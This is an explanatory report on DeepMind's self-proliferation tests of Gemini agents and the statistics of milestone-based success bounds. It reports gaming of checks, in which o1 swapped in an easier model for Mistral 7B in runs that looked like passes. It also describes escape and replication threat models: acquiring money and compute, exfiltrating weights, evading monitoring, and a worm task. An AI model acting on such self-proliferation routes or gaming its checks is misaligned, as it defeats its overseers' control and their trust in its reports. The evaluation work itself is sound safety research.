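# Google DeepMind's Self-Proliferation Tests of Gemini 1.0 and 1.5: Milestones, Expert Help and Bounds on Success

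## What self-proliferation means and what DeepMind tested

Self-proliferation is an AI agent's ability to set up copies of itself, or other agents, on other machines and to acquire the resources to keep them running. An agent here is a language model placed in software that lets it run commands, browse the web and act over many steps. In 2024 Google DeepMind tested agents built on its Gemini models on tasks that self-proliferation would require, such as installing a language model on a rented server. As far as later works report, no Gemini 1.0 or 1.5 model finished a task unaided, so the team had to estimate the chance of success without having seen one.

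Mary Phuong and colleagues at DeepMind described the tests in March 2024, in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. This account of the paper comes from later works that discuss it, some of them critical, so a few details remain uncertain.

### A definition in three parts

An agent proliferates by maintaining a network of AI agents with internet access, acquiring resources, and improving itself, according to DeepMind's definition as quoted in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025). The group, at Fudan University in Shanghai, reads the threat as a loop: the agent earns money, acquires computing power, starts more agents and improves them, and the larger fleet earns more money.

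Google's teams have not always used all three parts. A later revision of *Gemini* (2023), the Gemini Team's report on the 1.0 models, mentions acquiring resources and self-improvement but not a network of agents. *Gemma 2* (Riviere, Pathak and colleagues, 2024), a report on Google's smaller open models, mentions starting goal-directed agents on other machines and getting computing power to run them, but not self-improvement. The tests still seem to cover self-improvement. *GDM Dangerous Capabilities*, UK Government BEIS's public version of the tests, lists ten tasks, and three of them look from their names like self-improvement: inference efficiency, distillation (training a small model to imitate a larger one) and implementing a research paper.

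None of these versions requires an agent to copy *itself*. In the installation task the agent has to get Mistral 7B running, a small open model from the French company Mistral AI. Pan and colleagues object that an installed Mistral 7B cannot go on to replicate in its turn. They use a stricter notion, self-replication, which means creating a running, separate copy with the same functionality as the original. That is a fair point about where the danger lies. But a literal copy of a Gemini agent would need Gemini's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and those sit on Google's servers. Getting hold of them is a problem of theft and computer security, and a test of it would measure something rather different from the ability to rent a server and set up software. (Pan and colleagues mostly chose open models for their own experiments, precisely because a copy that calls a remote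 model dies when the developer switches the model off.)

The field has not settled on a list of the skills involved, either. *PropensityBench* (2025), a benchmark of risky behaviour in language models, found no well-established taxonomy of self-proliferation and based its own on the survival behaviour of living organisms.

### Where the idea came from

Pan and colleagues trace the concept to May 2023, when *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) set out a table of nine dangerous capabilities that developers should test for. Its entry for self-proliferation covers a model that breaks out of its local environment, through a software flaw or by persuading an engineer, and one that exploits gaps in the monitoring of its behaviour or smuggles out its own code and weights. It also covers a model that earns revenue, for instance through online piecework or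 ransomware, and spends it on cloud computing to run a large number of other AI systems. The entry does not include self-improvement, since the table lists building and adapting AI systems separately. DeepMind's later definition of self-proliferation includes self-improvement but no longer mentions breaking out of the local environment.

Shevlane and colleagues also distinguished whether a model is able to do such things from whether it is inclined to. DeepMind's self-proliferation tests measure ability. The agent receives the task as an instruction, so the results don't show what it would do unprompted. Shevlane and colleagues still wanted developers to treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misused it or that its goals went wrong. Worrying results could justify delaying a training run or holding back a release.

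The tasks themselves have a precursor in the work of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, formerly called ARC Evals. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, studied what they called autonomous replication and adaptation. A system has this capability to the extent that it can do four things on its own:

- make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime;
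- turn money or other resources into more computing power;
- install its own weights and supporting software on new systems, and improve itself;
- notice when a strategy is failing and switch to another.

Escape from the developer is also absent here, because METR's researchers wanted a threshold that would still bound the risk if the weights had leaked or been stolen, in which case the system would have nothing to escape from. They worried that nobody could easily say any longer what a system past the threshold could do. It might have years of running time and thousands or millions of copies, which could fine-tune themselves, build better tools or train their successors.

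### How an agent attempts a task

All four of METR's agents had the same basic structure, and Kinniment and colleagues illustrate it with a task about as simple as they come: summarize the file info.txt. A language model only produces text, so on its own it cannot open a file. The program around it, the scaffold, supplies the hands. A run of such a task goes roughly like this:

1. The scaffold sends the model a prompt containing the goal and the kinds of action available, such as running a command or using a text-based browser.
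2. The model writes some reasoning about what to do, and then an action, say the command that prints the file.
3. The scaffold picks the command out of the text and executes it on a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software.
4. The scaffold adds the reasoning, the command and its output to the prompt, and the model takes its next step with all of that in view. It can now write the summary and declare the task finished.

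An end-to-end run is one attempt at a whole task from the start, without help. METR's human overseers did sometimes step in, however, to fix faults in the browsing tool, play the people the agent was writing to, or override refusals. When a model wrote that it could not complete a task, an overseer replaced that sentence with one saying it would make a plan, then let it continue. These interventions kept the test focused on what the agent could do, without giving it hints about how to do it.

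METR ran four agents, three built on versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude, on twelve tasks. The tasks ranged from finding a password on a computer to carrying out a phishing attack on a consenting student, and included creating a Bitcoin wallet and installing an open language model on a cloud server. The researchers chose tasks they considered easier than replicating in the wild, so an agent that could do that should manage most or all of the twelve. Failing the tasks is therefore much stronger evidence that an agent can't replicate than passing them would be that it can.

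The agents completed only the easiest tasks. In the phishing run, which took more than a hundred actions, the agent left the target's university out of its instructions for background research, then wrote a personalized email based on facts about someone else with the same name. Kinniment and colleagues concluded that their agents were far from capable of autonomous replication. They did not claim to have bounded the risk from the underlying models, since fine-tuning or better scaffolds could turn those models into much stronger agents.

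Another limit of the design is that each agent attempted each task only once, for 48 runs in total. The researchers set the models to pick the most likely continuation every time, to make behaviour easier to reproduce. The runs are enough to show what kind of mistake an agent makes, but they give hardly any information about how often it would succeed.

### DeepMind's tests and the first verdict

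DeepMind tested Gemini 1.0 in two sizes, Pro and the more capable Ultra. The runs most likely took place in January 2024. Pan and colleagues give April, but the paper describing the runs was already out in March. DeepMind later tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, and *Gemma 2* lists that model's results alongside 1.0 Ultra's. Neither model completed any task end to end.

The revised *Gemini* report summarizes the tests in one sentence. The Gemini Team had tested whether agents powered by Pro and Ultra could do difficult tasks of the kind METR had used, and did not find them "close to succeeding on most such tasks". The team gave no counts and promised more detail in an upcoming paper. "Most" leaves open that the agents were close on some tasks. How close they came matters because the team described its dangerous-capability evaluations as an early warning system, which is only useful if someone can tell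 a near miss from a hopeless failure.

The verdict is now dated as a statement about AI in general, though the measurement problem DeepMind faced is much less so. Pan and colleagues reported that 11 of 32 systems built on open models could replicate themselves, but their test was narrower because the instructions included the login details for the target machine, which was a software container on the same physical server. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that an open model spread by itself across four virtual machines on three continents. An October 2026 review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), still judged the evidence on autonomous replication to be conflicting, with a substantial gap between doing the component tasks and replicating under realistic constraints, but it based this on two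 studies from 2025.

### Why ten failed runs settle so little

Suppose an agent succeeds at a task once in 10,000 runs, and a developer watches ten runs. If the runs are independent and each has success probability *p*, the chance that all ten fail is (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which is 99.9% for this agent and 100% for an agent that can never succeed. The developer will almost certainly see ten failures in either case, and so learns almost nothing about which agent was tested.

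| True success rate per run | Chance that ten runs all fail | Average number of runs per success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | no success ever |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.9% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 90.4% | 100 |
| 1 in 10 | 34.9% | 10 |
| 3 in 10 | 2.8% | 3.3 |

Ten failures become surprising only near the bottom of the table. They are decent evidence that the agent's success rate is below 30%, but very weak evidence for any tighter bound.

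Doing more runs is not a practical remedy when successes are very rare. In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, a close examination of DeepMind's methods, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) point out that the expected number of runs needed for one success is 1 divided by the success rate. For a rate of 1 in 10,000, that is 10,000 runs, and even then there is a 37% chance of having seen no success. To claim with 97.5% confidence that the rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000, a developer would need about 36,900 failures in a row. Each run can take a hundred steps or more, and in UK Government BEIS's version a human approves every step by default because the agent has open access to the web.

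Højmark and colleagues note that even a low probability of success may be unacceptable for tasks that pose significant risk. They also note that small improvements can change the success rate abruptly, because one mistake can derail a long task. If a task has 100 steps and any error is fatal, an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes in about 0.6% of runs, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes in 37%. Before that improvement, ten runs would very probably all have failed, just as they would for an agent with no prospect of ever doing the task.

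DeepMind used two methods to study tasks that the agent rarely or never completed. The first divided a task into milestones, intermediate stages that the agent attempted separately from prepared starting points, and multiplied the success rates to estimate the rate for the whole task. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, call this the milestone method. A task with a success rate of 1 in 10,000 might consist of four stages that the agent completes one time in ten, and ten runs at any one stage have a fair chance of producing at least one success. The second method was for stages at which the agent failed every time. A human expert chose among actions that the agent had proposed, and the team measured how much help these choices gave in bits of information.

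## The ten tasks and how they were divided into milestones

According to Pan and colleagues, DeepMind chose tasks that together cover the functions self-proliferation requires and the skills those functions share. Ten of the tasks are publicly available in Inspect Evals, a repository of community-contributed tests for language models. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) created the repository with Arcadia Impact, a British nonprofit, and the Vector Institute, a Canadian research centre, for use with UK AISI's testing software, Inspect.

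### What the tasks ask

The documentation names the tasks but does not describe them. Pan and colleagues describe the two installation tasks in a sentence each, and some milestones of two others are known. The other descriptions in the table are inferred from the task names, and matching tasks to the three parts of DeepMind's definition is also an interpretation. The last column gives the highest milestone number in UK Government BEIS's list, which covers only milestones that an agent can complete without a web browser, so the true number of milestones may be higher.

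| Task | What it involves | Part of self-proliferation | Milestones, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email setup | Getting a working email account | Groundwork for the rest, since most online services want an address | not stated |
| Install model | Installing Mistral 7B on a cloud server and using it to answer a simple question | Network of agents | 5 |
| Install web agent | Downloading natbot, a program that lets a language model operate a browser, and adapting it to a model already on the machine | Network of agents | 3 |
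| Bitcoin wallet | Creating a wallet and an address that can receive payments | Resources | 3 |
| Track employee | Gathering information about someone who works for an organisation | Resources, probably | 3 |
| Build product | Building a web application that uses data from an outside service | Resources | 6 |
| Celebrity endorsement | Getting a well-known person's backing for something | Resources, probably | 7 |
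| Inference efficiency | Making a model run faster or more cheaply | Self-improvement | 5 |
| Distillation | Training a small model to imitate a larger one | Self-improvement | 5 |
| Implement paper | Turning a published research method into working code | Self-improvement | 4 |

The installation tasks come closest to replication in the ordinary sense. A working agent needs a model and a scaffold, and DeepMind tested the two separately. In "Install model", the agent sets up a model, while in "Install web agent", a model is already in place and the agent adds the scaffold. An agent could therefore pass both without connecting a model it installed to a scaffold it installed. Pan and colleagues say DeepMind's tasks include passing Google Cloud's authentication and starting a server. In the Inspect Evals version, though, the evaluator fills in the names and locations of the available servers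 beforehand, so the agent doesn't have to raise money for one.

Other tasks concern money. A wallet lets an agent receive payments, and Build product looks like a way to earn them. The purpose of Track employee is less clear. Information about an employee would help an agent write a targeted phishing email of the kind METR had tested, which could lead to money or access, but this is a guess about DeepMind's reasons for including the task.

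The self-improvement tasks also overlap with resources. If an agent halves the computing cost of running a model, the same budget pays for twice as many copies. For Distillation, the evaluator supplies a Google key and a login for Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, which suggests that the teacher is a Google model and the student is an open one.

The browser list also gives some idea of the skills each task requires. An agent can complete every listed milestone of Install model, Distillation and Implement paper from the command line. It can complete only the third milestone of Track employee that way, and Email setup requires a browser throughout. An agent that writes good code but struggles to use websites would therefore perform quite unevenly across the ten tasks, and a single total would not show this.

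The set is not quite complete. Its labels run from SP01 to SP12 but skip 06 and 11, and Pan and colleagues describe a DeepMind task that is not among the ten. In that task, the agent has to write and run a simple worm (a program that spreads from machine to machine) that queries a language model while it runs. This task presumably has one of the two missing numbers.

### What the team did when an agent failed

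DeepMind had four ways of estimating how likely an agent was to complete a task, and turned to the next one only when the one before gave no estimate:

1. **End-to-end runs.** The agent attempts the whole task several times, and the share of successful runs is the estimate.
2. **Milestones.** If no run succeeds, the team does ten runs at each milestone and multiplies the success rates.
3. **Expert best-of-N.** If the agent fails all ten runs at a milestone, it tries that milestone again with help. At every step the model proposes a number of possible actions, 16 in DeepMind's tests according to UK Government BEIS. The expert goes through them from the most to the least probable and picks the first that seems to make progress.
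4. **Probability of a golden solution.** If that fails too, the team takes a correct solution written by a human and calculates how likely the model would have been to produce exactly that text.

From the third step on, the method is chosen for each milestone rather than for the task as a whole. For example, an agent might download wallet software and create a wallet unaided, and need the expert only to generate an address.

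Only the first two methods produce a success rate. Expert best-of-N produces a measure of help, in bits, and the golden solution produces a lower bound on the success rate that is usually far too low to be very useful. To calculate this bound, the team multiplies the probabilities that the model gives to each token (a word fragment that the model reads or writes) in the solution, including the written reasoning between commands. Suppose a solution has 200 tokens and the model gives each of them an 80% chance. The product is 0.8²⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻²⁰. The same model might still complete the stage half the time, because a huge number of other texts would also work, including some that differ only in a file name or phrase.

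### Where to cut

The milestone method assumes that an agent must complete every milestone in the given order to complete the task. Whether that is true depends on the task.

Bitcoin wallet is about as clean a case as one could hope for. Its milestones are:

1. download the software;
2. create a wallet;
3. generate an address.

An agent needs wallet software before it can create a wallet, and it normally needs the wallet to get an address. It is hard to think of a sensible route that skips or reorders these stages. Each stage also leaves something an evaluator can check.

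The order of the milestones is more doubtful in the Build product task. Its second milestone is signing up for Spoonacular, a service that supplies recipe and food data to other programs, and its third is installing Flask, a Python package for building web applications. Flask does not require a Spoonacular account, so an agent could install it first without harming the product. But the milestone sequence does not allow for an agent that has completed the third milestone and not the second. When milestones have a fixed order, the evaluator measures the agent's chance of success along one route, which can be lower than its overall chance of success.

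A team can handle a swap like that by merging the two stages into one, "account created and Flask installed", though this makes the division coarser. Other tasks can't be fixed so easily. If an agent has to fix several unrelated bugs in a program, any order works equally well. When the task is to build a website for an unusual board game, the agent's choice of programming framework in the first ten minutes changes every later stage, so a prepared state built with one framework has little relevance to an agent that would have chosen another.

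DeepMind's team found it hard to define milestones for the worm task because, they explained, it depends heavily on the model that the worm consults. In the wallet task, the agent under test takes every step, whereas a running worm gets some of its decisions from the other model. What happens next varies with that model's abilities, so an evaluator can't say in advance which intermediate states a successful worm would pass through.

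### Starting in the middle

A milestone run differs from a progress score because it begins from a prepared starting state. Pan and colleagues also divided their replication task into four milestones: getting access to the target machine, transferring the files, starting the model and starting the agent. But they used them to record how far each full run got, so if a system never passed the first milestone, the results would not show whether it could complete the other three.

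Suppose a task has five milestones and the agent passes each of them half the time. It reaches the start of the fifth in about 6% of full runs (0.5⁴), so ten full runs will most likely contain no attempt at the fifth milestone at all. If the evaluator instead starts ten runs at each milestone, every stage gets ten attempts. The cost is similar, since fifty runs that each cover a fifth of the task involve roughly as much work as ten runs that cover all of it. (In practice the full runs would be cheaper, because most of them end early, but that is also why they reveal so little.)

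To start a run at the third milestone of the wallet task, the evaluator has to set up a machine with the software installed and a wallet already created. The agent also has to know what it would know if it had done this work itself, such as where the wallet is and how to open it. Otherwise, the run would partly test whether the agent can make sense of someone else's half-finished work.

DeepMind used human-written golden solutions to prepare these states. The alternative is to let the agent attempt the first milestone, save the end states of its successful runs, and start each run at the second milestone from one of them, picked at random. Those states are closer to what the agent would really face, including any mess it tends to leave behind. But this only works if the agent has passed the earlier milestone at least once. Otherwise someone has to supply the solution, so DeepMind had the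 least choice of method on the tasks where Gemini did worst.

To apply results from runs that start from prepared states to an agent outside the test, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues have to assume that the agent is no more likely to pass a stage from a state it reached by itself than from the prepared one. They point out that the runs do not test this assumption. They also leave the work of constructing the states out of their cost calculations. That is reasonable for a mathematical result, but this work may be a large part of an actual team's costs.

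### Who decides that a stage is complete

In DeepMind's tests, people watched the runs and decided when the agent had passed or failed a milestone. Some rule for ending an attempt is necessary because an agent's failure is rarely obvious. The agent may repeat the same command forty times or start on work that belongs to the next milestone. A fixed limit on the number of actions is simpler, but it may cut off a slow agent that was about to succeed.

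Automatic grading is quicker and more consistent, and Højmark and colleagues used it for their own experiments. Their agents had to submit an answer at each stage, which a program compared with the correct one. But the instructions then have to specify what to submit and when, which gives away part of the solution in any task where the main difficulty is working out what to do. Automatic grading also produces false failures when an agent solves a stage but forgets to submit the result or formats it incorrectly. A language model could grade more flexibly, but on the hardest tasks it would be marking solutions to problems it can't reliably solve.

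Checks that are too simple can make the opposite error of passing runs that failed. When OpenAI tested its o1 model on a task much like Install model, it read all the passing runs and found that major parts of the work were missing. In several runs, according to OpenAI's report as quoted by Pan and colleagues, o1 had used an easier model in place of Mistral 7B. A program that only checked whether *some* model answered a question would have counted those runs as successes. When the expected number of successes is close to zero, one mistaken pass greatly changes the estimate, so there is a strong case for having a human check every apparent success.

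### What the evaluator has to choose

So the number the milestone method produces depends both on the agent and on how the testers set up the test. They decide how many milestones to use, what order to put them in, where the starting states come from and how many runs to do at each milestone.

Dividing a task into more milestones makes each one easier, which raises the chance of seeing at least some successes. It also means preparing more starting states and creates more places where a capable agent might depart from the planned route. The gain in precision levels off quickly. In simulations by Højmark and colleagues, most of it came from the first division, and sixteen milestones did hardly better than eight. DeepMind's divisions, with between three and seven known milestones per task, therefore look sensible. The number of milestones also affects the bound on success for an agent that fails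 all of them, because the bound comes from multiplying one uncertain rate per milestone.

The nine tasks with a figure in the table have at least 41 milestones between them, so ten runs per milestone means at least 410 runs for a single model, before any expert help. With people watching, that is a lot of work, which may explain why the team didn't do a hundred per milestone.

### The Inspect Evals version

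The public version originally offered three modes, matching the first three of DeepMind's four methods. In end-to-end mode, the agent gets the whole task. In milestone mode, the user picks a task and a milestone number, follows that task's instructions to set up the starting state, and decides whether the agent may use a browser. In expert best-of-N mode, the user runs the same milestones, but a human chooses among the proposed actions. In an earlier edition of the documentation by UK Government BEIS, the default is 16 proposals, to match DeepMind's paper, and the agent gets three retries if its response doesn't follow the required format.

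Only two of the three modes remain. According to the later documentation, the maintainers removed expert best-of-N because it was broken, and users are welcome to restore it from the project's history and repair it. The short description at the top of the same page still lists all three. Neither edition offers the golden-solution calculation as a mode. Someone who runs the tests today and sees ten failures at a milestone can therefore go no further with the software, whereas DeepMind's team would have brought in an expert at that point. The tasks are still available, and UK AISI's *Evals*, the catalogue for Inspect, lists them under "Scheming".

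Both modes require human approval by default, to stop an agent from sending spam, downloading something malicious or permanently deleting files. Approving steps is separate from helping the agent, and an operator who refused a step because it looked unproductive would be giving the agent a hint. Users who trust the model can turn off approval for particular tools.

The user chooses the number of runs. The example commands specify one run, not ten, and they use Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller model than the ones DeepMind reported on. The settings for Install model can also produce invalid runs. A user who enters two server names and two locations gets four runs, one for each combination. Unless a server of each name exists in both locations, two of those runs send the agent to look for a machine that isn't there. Those runs would be recorded as agent failures, and if every other run also failed,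 the results would not show which ones were invalid.

The repository keeps the milestone solutions and hints in an encrypted file so that they don't end up in the training data of future models, which could then pass the tests from memory. But the password is in the setup instructions on the same page. The encryption will stop a program that collects text in bulk, but it is much weaker protection against the agent under test, which has a browser and could look up its task.

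## From failed milestones to an upper bound on success

The milestone runs give a count of successes and failures for each stage, but a developer wants to know how likely the agent would be to complete the whole task in a single attempt. DeepMind estimated this by multiplying the success probabilities for the stages. When the agent had never succeeded, the team also needed a prior assumption about how capable it might be. Figures below without a named source are new calculations for this report.

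### The product formula

Højmark and colleagues write the chance of full success as a product with one factor per milestone:

P(task) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × P(M₃ | M₂) × … × P(Mₙ | Mₙ₋₁)

Here Mᵢ stands for passing the *i*-th milestone, and the vertical bar means "given that". In the Bitcoin wallet task, P(M₁) is the chance that the agent downloads the wallet software starting from nothing. P(M₂ | M₁) is the chance that it creates a wallet once it has the software, and P(M₃ | M₂) is the chance that it generates an address once it has a wallet. If these were 80%, 50% and 90%, the agent would complete the task in 36% of attempts.

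This works even if the stages are related. An agent might do better at the second stage after passing the first, for example because both depend on the same good plan. The product is still right as long as the second factor is the success rate among attempts that actually reached the second stage. Runs from prepared starting states only approximate that rate, and the product leaves out any success that doesn't follow the planned order.

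### Why splitting a task reduces noise

If an agent passes each of a task's two milestones one time in twenty, its true success rate for the whole task is 1 in 400, or 0.25%.

With 100 end-to-end runs, there is a 78% chance of no success at all, which gives an estimate of zero. A single success gives an estimate of 1%, which is four times too high, so no possible result is close to the truth. With 100 runs at each milestone, the evaluator will typically see around five successes at each. Four successes at one and six at the other, for example, give an estimate of 4% × 6% = 0.24%. The chance that either milestone produces no success is only about 1%.

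The usual measure of this noise is the variance, the average squared distance between the estimate and its average value. For *N* end-to-end runs with success rate *p*, it is *p*(1 − *p*)/*N*, which here is 2.49 × 10⁻⁵. For the product of two milestone estimates it is

(*p*₁² + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*N*) × (*p*₂² + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*N*) − (*p*₁*p*₂)²

and this comes to 2.60 × 10⁻⁶, a little more than nine and a half times smaller. In more familiar units, the typical error falls from 0.50 to 0.16 percentage points.

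Højmark and colleagues prove that, with equal numbers of runs, splitting a task into necessary milestones never increases the variance. Their proof uses a simplified formula that would give a gain of 10.5 in this example, but the conclusion doesn't depend on the simplification. With one run per milestone, the two methods have the same variance because the product of the milestone success rates is 1 if every stage succeeds and 0 otherwise. As the number of runs grows, the variance of the milestone estimate shrinks at least as fast as that of the end-to-end estimate.

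This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of milestones, though. In 100 end-to-end runs, the agent fails the first stage about 95 times. If the evaluator stops those runs there, the 100 runs take only about 105 stage attempts, compared with 200 for the milestone method. For the same number of stage attempts, milestones reduce the variance by a factor of about five. The advantage grows quickly as success becomes rarer. For a task with four stages, each of which the agent passes one time in ten, 100 runs per milestone give about 240 times less variance than 100 end-to-end runs.

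Similar methods are used outside AI. Højmark and colleagues connect this one to subset simulation, which engineers use to estimate how often a structure or machine will fail. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues trace the general idea of estimating a rare event's probability through a chain of less rare events to work on particle transmission published in 1951.

### What to do with a row of zeros

The gain in precision helps little if the agent never succeeds at one of the milestones. If it fails all ten attempts at a milestone, its observed success rate there is zero. Multiplying the milestone rates together then gives zero for the full task, which would imply that the agent could never do it.

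DeepMind dealt with this by taking a Bayesian approach, which treats each milestone's success rate as uncertain. It starts from a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each possible rate is before any run, and updates it with the results to get a posterior distribution, which describes how plausible each rate is afterwards. According to Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, DeepMind's team used a separate uniform prior for each milestone, so every rate from 0% to 100% was equally plausible at the start.

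This is the textbook choice for someone with no prior information. *Bayesian Statistics*, Botts's introduction for reliability engineers, describes it as Beta(1,1), a member of the family of beta distributions. Updating it requires only addition. After *x* successes in *n* runs, the posterior is Beta(1 + *x*, 1 + *n* − *x*), and its mean is (*x* + 1)/(*n* + 2). An agent that passes three runs out of ten gets a mean of 4/12, slightly above the observed 3/10. An agent that fails all ten gets 1/12.

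So the prior acts like two imaginary runs, one success and one failure, added to the real ones. This hardly matters when there are plenty of real successes, but when there are none, the imaginary success is the only reason the estimate isn't zero. Højmark and colleagues note that with both prior parameters set to 0 instead of 1, the Bayesian mean becomes the product of the observed rates.

For an upper bound, the evaluator needs the whole posterior and not only its mean. After ten failures the posterior is Beta(1,11), and the probability that the true rate exceeds some value *x* is (1 − *x*)¹¹. Setting this to 2.5% gives

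*x* = 1 − 0.025^(1/11) ≈ 28.5%

which means that, given the uniform prior, there is a 97.5% probability that the agent's success rate at this milestone is below 28.5%.

The final step is to combine the milestones. There is no convenient formula for the distribution of a product of beta distributions, but it is easy to simulate. Botts gives the recipe for a machine that works only if all its parts work, which has the same structure as a task that succeeds only if all its milestones do:

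1. Draw one possible success rate for each milestone from its posterior.
2. Multiply the draws to get one possible success rate for the whole task.
3. Repeat this thousands of times, and find the value that 97.5% of the products fall below.

### The "Implement paper" record

The full record is available for one published case, the task "Implement paper". Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues report that Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra both failed all ten unguided runs at each of its four milestones. DeepMind's 97.5% upper bound on the probability of success in one complete attempt was below one in 2,700.

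The arithmetic checks out. Each milestone has the posterior Beta(1,11) with mean 1/12, and since the team treated the milestones as independent, the mean of the product is the product of the means:

(1/12)⁴ = 1/20,736

After these forty failures, the success rate (the product) has a median of about 1 in 138,000 and a 97.5% point of about 1 in 2,735. The mean is well above the median because there is still a small posterior probability that the agent is moderately good at all four stages, which would make the product much higher.

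Multiplying the four separate bounds, instead of running the simulation, gives 0.285⁴, or about one in 150, which is 18 times looser than the simulated bound. Although means can be multiplied in this way, the product of four 97.5th percentiles is not the 97.5th percentile of the product. For each milestone there is a 2.5% chance that the true rate is above 28.5%, so the chance that all four rates are above it is 0.025⁴, about 4 in 10 million. The product can also exceed one in 150 in other ways, for instance if one rate is very high and the others are middling, but the total probability is still far below 2.5%. One in 150 is therefore a valid bound, but much more cautious than one with a 2.5% chance of being exceeded.

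The two models have identical records on this task, so they get identical bounds, even though one may have come much closer to succeeding than the other.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also caution that a Bayesian bound differs in kind from a classical confidence bound. The procedure for calculating a confidence bound is guaranteed to give one that is too low at most 2.5% of the time, whatever the agent's true success rates. DeepMind's bound describes what to believe after the test if the uniform priors were reasonable before it, and it doesn't have that guarantee.

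For this record, however, the classical calculation gives a tighter upper bound than the Bayesian one. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues look for the milestone success rates with the largest product that still leave at least a 2.5% chance of forty failures. That rate is 8.8% at every milestone, and 0.088⁴ is about 1 in 16,600. An agent whose full success rate was as high as 1 in 2,735 would have failed all forty runs at most 0.26% of the time. The classical version holds only if the evaluator fixed the number of runs in advance and would have claimed nothing had any run succeeded. The Bayesian bound is looser because many combinations of rates give a product above the classical limit. Each combination is implausible, but together they have more than a 2.5% probability.

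Someone who accepts the product formula therefore has little reason to think DeepMind's bound was too low for this task. The doubts are about the formula itself and how the result changes when an evaluator makes slightly different choices.

### How much the priors contribute

A uniform prior on each milestone's success rate favors failure on a task with several milestones. Before any run, each milestone has a mean success rate of 1/2, so the mean for the whole task is (1/2)⁴, or 1/16, with four milestones and 1/1,024 with ten.

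The upper bounds are just as odd, because they can be low before any test is run. With no data, a classical upper bound is 100%, but the 97.5% bound from the milestone method is already 34% for a task with four milestones and 0.83% for a task with ten. An evaluator could divide a task into ten milestones, run no tests, and report a 97.5% probability that the agent succeeds less than 1% of the time. Under a uniform prior on the end-to-end success rate, ten failed runs would give a bound of 28.5%, not much better than the 34% from four untested milestones, and reaching 0.83% would take about 440 failures in a row.

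Reliability engineers have known about this for decades. In *Bayesian Reliability*, a tutorial for defence testers, Wilson and Fronczyk (2016) show that putting uniform priors on the three components of a system that fails if any one of them fails produces a pessimistic prior for the whole system. Each additional component makes that prior more pessimistic. They advise specifying such priors "with considerable care".

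This pessimism errs on the safe side when the test is of a weapon or a medical device, because the analyst doubts that the device works until there is evidence that it does. In a test for dangerous capabilities, it errs the other way, because the danger is that the agent succeeds, and a prior that favors failure also favors the conclusion that the agent is safe.

One might instead start with a uniform prior for the whole task and choose milestone priors to match. Halverson (1973), in *Selection of Prior Distributions for Bayesian Reliability Assessment*, a study for the US Air Force, tried this with beta distributions. For parts that must all work, the priors that gave a uniform result for the system had negative parameters. Interpreted as test records, these priors implied more successes than tests. They favoured success so strongly because the success rates of the parts are multiplied together.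 For a four-stage task to have a mean success rate of 50%, each stage needs a mean of about 84%, so a uniform prior for the whole task requires considerable optimism about each stage.

The table applies three priors to the Implement paper record. The second is the Jeffreys prior, Beta(½,½), a common alternative to the uniform prior. Wilson and Fronczyk list it among the priors that statisticians regard as objective. The third is uniform over the probability of success on the whole task. The bounds in the second and third rows are approximate.

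| Prior on each milestone | Mean for the whole task before testing | Mean after forty failures | 97.5% bound after forty failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, as DeepMind used | 1 in 16 | 1 in 20,736 | 1 in 2,735 |
| Jeffreys | 1 in 16 | 1 in 234,256 | 1 in 30,000 |
| Chosen to make the whole task uniform | 1 in 2 | 1 in 7,700 | 1 in 1,100 |

An analyst could defend any of the three priors as a way of assuming nothing, yet their bounds differ by a factor of nearly 30 on identical data. All three bounds are small, so the choice hardly matters if the question is whether the agent succeeds more than 1% of the time. But a developer with a threshold of 1 in 2,000 would pass the model under two of the priors and not under the third, and a technical choice is an uncomfortable basis for that decision.

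Uniform priors also pull down the estimates for capable agents. Suppose an agent passes all ten runs at each of ten milestones. The posterior mean for each milestone is 11/12, so the estimate for the whole task is (11/12)¹⁰, or 42%. DeepMind used milestones only when end-to-end runs had produced no success, so it would rarely have seen a case this extreme. Still, making an easy stage its own milestone lowers the estimate a little, even if the agent always passes it.

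### How much the division contributes

The number of milestones matters even more than the prior. Suppose an evaluator has forty runs to spend, and the agent fails every one of them however the evaluator divides the task:

| Milestones | Failures at each | Mean before testing, uniform priors | Mean after forty failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (end-to-end) | 40 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 42 |
| 2 | 20 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 484 |
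| 4 | 10 | 1 in 16 | 1 in 20,736 |
| 8 | 5 | 1 in 256 | 1 in 5.8 million |
| 10 | 4 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 60 million |

With four milestones, the priors lower the estimate by a factor of 16, and the runs lower it by a further factor of 1,296. The estimate is almost 3,000 times lower with ten milestones, even though each has only four runs.

Changing the statistical method doesn't remove this effect. Under the classical method, forty failures divided equally among *k* milestones give a bound of 0.088 to the power *k*, so each extra milestone makes the bound about eleven times tighter with the same total number of failures. This is partly reasonable, because an agent that fails at ten milestones, all of which it must pass, has shown more weakness than one that fails at a single milestone. Evaluators also can't produce the effect at will, because splitting a hard stage into many small ones tends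 to create some that the agent passes, and the record then no longer consists only of failures.

But the effect does make it hard to compare bounds between tasks. Bitcoin wallet has three known milestones and Celebrity endorsement has at least seven. If an agent failed ten runs at every one of them, the mean would be 1 in 1,728 for the first task and about 1 in 36 million for the second. Most people would say of both results that the agent couldn't do any of the task. The estimates differ by a factor of about 20,000 only because the testers divided the tasks into different numbers of milestones.

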